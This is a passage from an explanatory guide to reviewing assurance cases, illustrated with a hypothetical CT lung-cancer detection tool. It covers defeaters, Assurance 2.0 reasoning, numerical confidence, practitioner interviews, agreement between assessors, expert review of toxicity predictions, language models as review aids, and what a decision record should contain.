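| Sub-claim 2 | Radiologists miss no more cancers with the tool than without it | A study of radiologists reading scans both ways |
| Sub-claim 3 | Hospitals receive the version that the company tested | Software version records |
| Side claim | If these three hold, nothing else makes the tool unacceptably dangerous | The company's analysis of possible harms |

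The side claim is the first part of this case to fail, although an author may leave it out because it sounds obvious. A false alarm can send a healthy person for a biopsy, and none of the three sub-claims limits the number of false alarms, so the company has to add a fourth that does.

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose the assessor discovers that, as described earlier, 30 of the 100 patients with cancer also had scans in the training set. The tool found cancer in 62 of the other 70, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 95%, so the evidence no longer quite supports a claim of at least 80%.

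The company could lower the claim to 75%, and the assessor would then have to decide whether that is acceptable. Suppose the company instead tests the tool on 100 new patients with cancer and the tool finds 90. The combined result is 152 of 170, with a lower limit of about 84%. This resolves the defeater, so sub-claim 1 stands.

Another defeater is that few of these patients were over 75, and the company may be unable to find more patients of that age before the decision is due. The assessor can accept this as a remaining doubt if the radiologist's own reading limits the harm, and can attach conditions, such as a warning in the instructions and a deadline for further results. The doubt and the reason for accepting it both stay in the case.

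### A stricter kind of assurance case

In many assurance cases, the sub-claims make the top claim more plausible without guaranteeing it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method in which each step should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Where this can't be achieved, the case should show the gap. An assessor can then attach every doubt to a particular claim, including the side claims, rather than to the reasoning between claims.

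The method restricts authors to five kinds of step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the same five in template arguments for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. In the CT tool's case, they would work as follows:

- Decomposition splits the top claim into sub-claims.
- Concretion replaces a vague phrase, such as "finds most cancers", with "finds at least 80%".
- Substitution carries a result over from the tested version to the version in hospitals.
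- Calculation derives the lower limit of 84% from 152 cancers found out of 170.
- Evidence incorporation connects the test report to the claim that the tool found 152 of 170.

The last step deliberately claims very little. A test report can establish what happened in the test, but inferring anything about future patients is a separate step with its own assumptions. Even the factual claim must be worded carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the claim that a system has "passed N tests", which is true of almost any system if nobody counts the failures in between. The statistics for failure-free testing require the claim that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures.

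Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as the overlap between training and test patients did. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital's report that the tool found only 60% of the cancers in its patients.

#### Would the evidence look the same if the claim were false?

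Evidence can fit a claim perfectly and still say little about whether it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the two probabilities, where e is the evidence and c the claim:

weight = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] ÷ [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

The weight lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the claim is that radiologists still read every scan carefully, and the company reports that all of them completed its training course. If full completion is 95% likely whether or not they read carefully, the weight of this evidence is zero. Suppose instead that the company hid some scans among the ordinary ones, each with a cancer that the tool had not marked, and radiologists caught at least eight in ten of these cancers. If careful readers would catch that many 80% of the time and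 careless readers 20% of the time, the weight is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.6.

These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend ratings such as low, medium and high instead. The comparison is useful even without numbers, because an assessor who makes it will notice that the training certificates are irrelevant.

On their account, a case is complete when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always be left, but someone must have examined each one and consciously accepted it. This standard is demanding, and nobody can be certain of meeting it, because an assessor can't list doubts that nobody has thought of.

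### Putting a number on confidence

Confidence is how sure an assessor is that a claim about a tool is true, such as "The tool finds at least 80% of cancers". Assessors are often less confident in stronger claims. For example, an assessor can be more confident that the tool finds at least 70% of cancers than that it finds at least 80%.

One way to state confidence is as a subjective probability, a person's judgement expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Assurance 2.0 includes two rules for combining such numbers:

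- Product: if every step is deductive and the sub-claims are independent, multiply the confidence in each.
- Sum of doubts: subtract each confidence from 1 to get the doubt, and add up the doubts. The total is the most doubt that the claim above can inherit from its sub-claims.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but to be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95, and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. If an assessor were 95% confident in each part, multiplying the confidences would give 70% for the whole, and adding the doubts would give 65%.

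Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where a part depends on a judgement about the future. A full case also has many more than seven parts. They suggest separate lines of argument for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong. But two studies of the CT tool that used the same scans would not be independent.

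Another way to state confidence is to count defeaters. If a case has 12 recorded defeaters and ten have been resolved, the score is written 10|12 and read as "ten out of twelve". The score isn't a probability, and the two unresolved defeaters could be trivial, or either could be fatal to the case. The count also depends on wording, because an author can phrase an ordinary claim negatively to make it a defeater and then resolve it at once. Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its level before the doubt was raised.

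### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks. Nine had worked on cases for cars, six in defence, four in aviation and three in health, and some had worked in several fields. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance.

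All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, mostly to make sure a case covered the expected topics. Only five described checking each step of the argument to see whether the sub-claims supported the claim above them. That number is worryingly low, because a reviewer can correct the wording and layout of a case without testing its logic. One participant thought people put too much faith in peer review.

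Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. They gave several reasons:

- Nobody has shown that the methods produce trustworthy results.
- People who understand a system well may be unable to turn that understanding into reliable probabilities.
- Two experts may choose quite different numbers, with no way to tell whose are better.
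- A regulator could ask how the team arrived at 86%, and the answer would be a calculation that few people in the room could follow.

Some went further and argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". A manager who sees 86% may stop asking questions, but would have to look at the evidence if there were no number.

The methods also take a lot of work. One of them needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. For an industrial case with about 500 claims and other elements, someone would have to choose and defend at least 1,500 numbers.

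At least 12 of the 13 critics had never tried a numerical method on a real system, so their opinions aren't reports of failure in practice. But other evidence supports them. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods and changed the original examples, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, every method could produce implausible results. The certification experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed had a similar doubt about measuring explainability.

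An assessor can still use rough numbers to decide what to examine. If lowering the confidence in sub-claim 2 from 95% to 70% would change the decision, and the same change to sub-claim 3 wouldn't, the assessor should spend the week on the study of radiologists. The assessor can do this without believing that the final percentage is right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found that producing estimates can improve a safety case, even though they had trouble with the estimates themselves.

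### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. People who write assurance cases are especially prone to it, because their task is to argue that the system is safe. Reading the assurance case can bias assessors in the same way. An assessor who starts with the CT company's list of possible harms will check that the company has dealt with each one, and may never ask which harms are missing.

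One remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters. A participant in Diemert and colleagues' study worked for a company that had written a safety case for every product release. The first time the team set out to doubt its own case, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, roughly half of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but the people and the product hadn't changed, so the change of task is the most likely explanation.

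Participants said that a search for defeaters, unlike other safety analyses, has no rule for when it is complete. An assessor could set a time limit in advance, or stop when a colleague new to the file finds nothing important to add, but neither rule guarantees a complete search.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim, which a separate team could write. For the CT tool, that team would argue that the tool is not safe enough. Its job is easier than the company's, because it needs only one strong defeater, whereas the company has to defend every step.

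#### Forming a view before reading the developer's

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a procedure designed to keep reviewers from adopting the developer's view or each other's. Six outside reviewers used it on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
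2. The group checked the scope and logic of the case and drew up its own description of the system.
3. The reviewers worked out for themselves how the system could cause serious harm.
4. In parallel, some weighed the evidence while others looked for counterexamples to the argument.
5. The team wrote three counter-cases.

Two reviewers examined the logic of the whole argument by taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team recommends that reviewers also judge for themselves how much risk remains, and which parts of the case are weakest, before they read the developer's judgement. An assessor of the CT tool could do this in an afternoon, then compare their list of harms with the company's. The assessor could ask about any harm the company left out, such as radiologists who stop looking beyond the marks, and would also learn of any that the assessor had missed.

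At the end, the reviewers reread their first notes and found a few significant points that nobody had followed up. Assessors should therefore keep their notes of first impressions, even untidy ones.

The review took about four person-months of work over three months. The team had little contact with the developer, so it had to reconstruct information it would otherwise have requested. With closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A notified body can do this because it can send questions at any point.

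There is little evidence that this procedure works better than ordinary careful reading. No second team reviewed the same case by another method, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to invent the method they used. Many of the concerns the team later developed had already come up in the first individual readings, though the reviewers had studied the method the week before. This suggests that having several people read the case separately may provide much of the benefit with far less effort.

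The reviewers also tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This counters the author's bias towards finding the system safe, but it can bias reviewers towards finding it unsafe. The procedure, like explanation methods, therefore needs testing on sound systems as well as faulty ones.

### How often assessors agree

If two competent assessors read the same file and reach different conclusions, the certificate depends partly on who does the assessment. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports a small test of agreement between assessors. Two assessors separately scored 15 security measures in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Both used written definitions of each score and a list of the files that counted as evidence.

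They gave the same score on 18 of the 30 items (60%) and came within one level on 29 (96.7%). The second figure is high partly because the scale has only four levels, so two people picking scores at random would come within one level about 63% of the time. The study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is 0.41 if every difference counts equally, 0.58 if a difference of two levels counts twice as much as a difference of one, and 0.73 if it counts four times as much. Because the value varies this much, anyone quoting it should say which weighting was used.

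Half of the 18 matching scores were zeros, where both assessors had found nothing to score. They agreed on nine of the 21 items where at least one of them had found something. Assessors seem to agree much more easily that evidence is missing than on how good the evidence is.

Most disagreements arose where a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it. For example, one assessor gave a project 0 for scanning its code for vulnerabilities, while the other gave it 2. The same problem would arise with the CT tool if the company wrote in its manual that two doctors label every scan but the file contained no record of the second doctor's labels.

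Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to affect the final results much, because nearly all were of one level. But their rules give some reason to doubt this. A program combines the scores into a rating of how feasible each type of attack is, and a 0 on an essential measure can by itself produce the worst rating. In seven of the 12 disagreements, only one of the two assessors gave a 0. Although the program always gives the same rating for the same scores, it can't remove disagreement about the scores.

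The assessors settled their differences by reviewing the evidence again together, and they kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. This is a sensible rule for safety if the report also includes both original scores. Otherwise, a reader will see a 0 and not know that two experts had disagreed about it.

The study covers two people, neither of whom had to decide whether to approve anything, and 30 items. Evidence about regulators' decisions comes mostly from medicines. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Kashoki and colleagues found that the two agencies reached the same decision on more than 90% of 107 applications. Both agencies approve most of the medicines that reach them, so they would often agree by chance. They also have long-established standards for drug trials, and comparable standards don't yet exist for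 most AI systems. Little is known about how often two notified bodies would make the same decision about the same AI file, which matters because the manufacturer chooses between them.

### Expert review of toxicity predictions

Drug regulation offers a rare measurement of what experts add to a computer's output. Medicines can contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, some of which could damage DNA and cause cancer. ICH M7, an international guideline on these impurities, lets companies use a chemical's structure to predict this danger instead of testing the chemical on bacteria. A company must use two kinds of software, one based on rules written by experts and one based on statistical patterns in past test results. If neither finds a reason for concern, the company can treat the impurity as harmless. An expert may review the predictions and overrule them with a written justification.

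For example, the software may flag part of an impurity's structure that also occurs in the drug. If the drug has that part in the same chemical surroundings and passed the bacterial test, the expert can argue that the flag is a false alarm.

Before the guideline existed, *In Silico Methods Combined with Expert Knowledge Rule Out Mutagenic Potential of Pharmaceutical Impurities* (Dobo et al., 2012) surveyed eight companies about their success with such predictions. Predictions that a chemical was harmless were right 94% of the time when they came from software alone, and 99% of the time when experts had interpreted the software's output. Using several programs instead of one made no significant difference.

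This is good evidence that experts can catch dangerous errors, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how many harmless chemicals they would reject. Experts could raise it by rejecting every doubtful chemical. Later work has dealt largely with how to carry out the review. *Establishing Best Practise in the Application of Expert Review of Mutagenicity under ICH M7* (Barber and colleagues, 2015) sets out principles for it, and Amberg and colleagues published guidance in 2019 on chemicals for which the software can't give a clear answer.

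Assessors of AI systems shouldn't expect the same improvement, because they rarely find out about their mistakes and so have little chance to correct them. A chemist can compare an impurity with similar chemicals that have already been tested, and a fairly cheap laboratory test can show whether the chemist was right. An assessor who approves the CT tool may not learn for years whether the decision was good, and may never learn whether a rejected tool would have been safe.

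### AI as the assessor's aid

An assurance case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, which makes using a language model to help review it attractive. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four published assurance cases: two for car systems, one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for messaging software. The models reviewed each case against four criteria, such as whether the evidence supported the main claim and whether the argument had defeaters, using three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

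One of the researchers rated every review on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. When the instructions set out the steps to follow, the reviews were informative, with average ratings mostly between 1 and 2. Without those steps, the models tended to give vague advice and the reviews were less useful, with most averages between 2 and 4.

The models found some real faults. In the pump's case, one model found that nothing supported the claim that the company had dealt with the risk of an overdose. Another listed every label that the authors had mistakenly used twice. But the models also referred to parts of a case that didn't exist. One reported that a claim lacked evidence when the case contained some, apparently because another claim had the same label. Because the models hadn't been given documents from outside the cases, they also reported gaps that those documents might have filled.

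The models also rated the quality of each case. Their average ratings were similar, but they agreed on individual cases only about as often as expected by chance, with kappa between −0.16 and 0.15. This may be partly because most ratings were near the middle of the scale, and kappa can be low when ratings vary little. Even so, a company that could choose which model reviewed its case might get a better rating without changing the case.

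The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting weakness is that the researchers had no complete list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed. Planting known faults, as in the experiment on explanations suggested earlier, would make this measurable and could also show whether assessors find more of them with a model's help.

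In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose estimating confidence this way with language models in place of the experts, so that others can repeat the process and read all the reasoning. This addresses the complaint that nobody can reproduce an expert's number, but the estimates could still be consistently wrong.

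Notified bodies have begun to discuss these tools in public. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports on a conference panel in Barcelona about how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI. UKAS and DAkkS, the British and German national accreditation bodies, check the competence of organisations that certify products. They published *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) to help certifiers work out how existing rules, many of which don't mention any particular technology, apply when they use AI. The guidance creates no new requirements. There is little public evidence of how many notified bodies use AI in their reviews, or for which tasks.

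The safest tasks for a model are those whose results an assessor can check quickly, such as finding every mention of patients over 75 in a 2,000-page file. Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is riskier, because an assessor can check that judgement only by repeating the work. Assessors should write down their own doubts before reading the model's list, for the same reason that they should do so before reading the developer's. If the manufacturer used the same model to write the case, the model may miss the same gap both times.

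### What a decision record needs

Auditability means that a second competent person can trace how an assessor reached a decision and check whether the evidence supports it. That person doesn't have to agree. A record for the CT tool might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for marking possible lung cancers in adults, with a radiologist reading every scan. Covers version 3.2 only |
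| Evidence relied on | Results for 170 patients with cancer, after the assessor excluded 30 who were also in the training data. Study of radiologists with and without the tool |
| Doubts accepted | Few patients over 75 |
| Dissent | The second assessor would have excluded patients over 75 until the company had tested more of them |
| Conditions | Warning in the instructions. Results for 150 more patients over 75 with cancer within 12 months |
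| Reasons | Radiologists read every scan and missed no more cancers with the tool than without it, so a missed mark should not leave an older patient worse off than before |

The evidence entry has to identify exact versions. Huang and colleagues require a report to specify the version of the system, the files that counted as evidence, the scoring guide and the rules for combining scores. Each set of rules gets a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the rules), and a log gives the reason for every revision. Without these details, a second assessor who gets a different result can't tell whether the first one made a mistake or used different material.

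Assessors should keep resolved doubts in the full record. If it doesn't mention the 30 patients from the training set, a second assessor who finds the overlap will have to investigate it again. Some of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed worried that readers unfamiliar with defeaters would see a list of resolved problems as a sign of a bad product. The public summary can leave out resolved doubts for that reason.

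Dissent needs its own entry because a final decision otherwise looks unanimous. If the tool later turns out to miss cancers in older patients, the record will show that one assessor foresaw the problem and why the other considered the risk acceptable. Over many decisions, a certifier could use these entries to learn whose doubts tend to be justified and give its assessors some of the feedback they usually lack.

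The reasons are the hardest entry to write well. "The benefits outweigh the risks" would fit any approval, so a second assessor can't test it. The reason in the table holds only if radiologists keep reading every scan as carefully as before. If a hospital's data later show that they spend half as long on scans that the tool leaves unmarked, anyone with the record can see that the reason no longer holds and that the certifier needs to reopen the decision.
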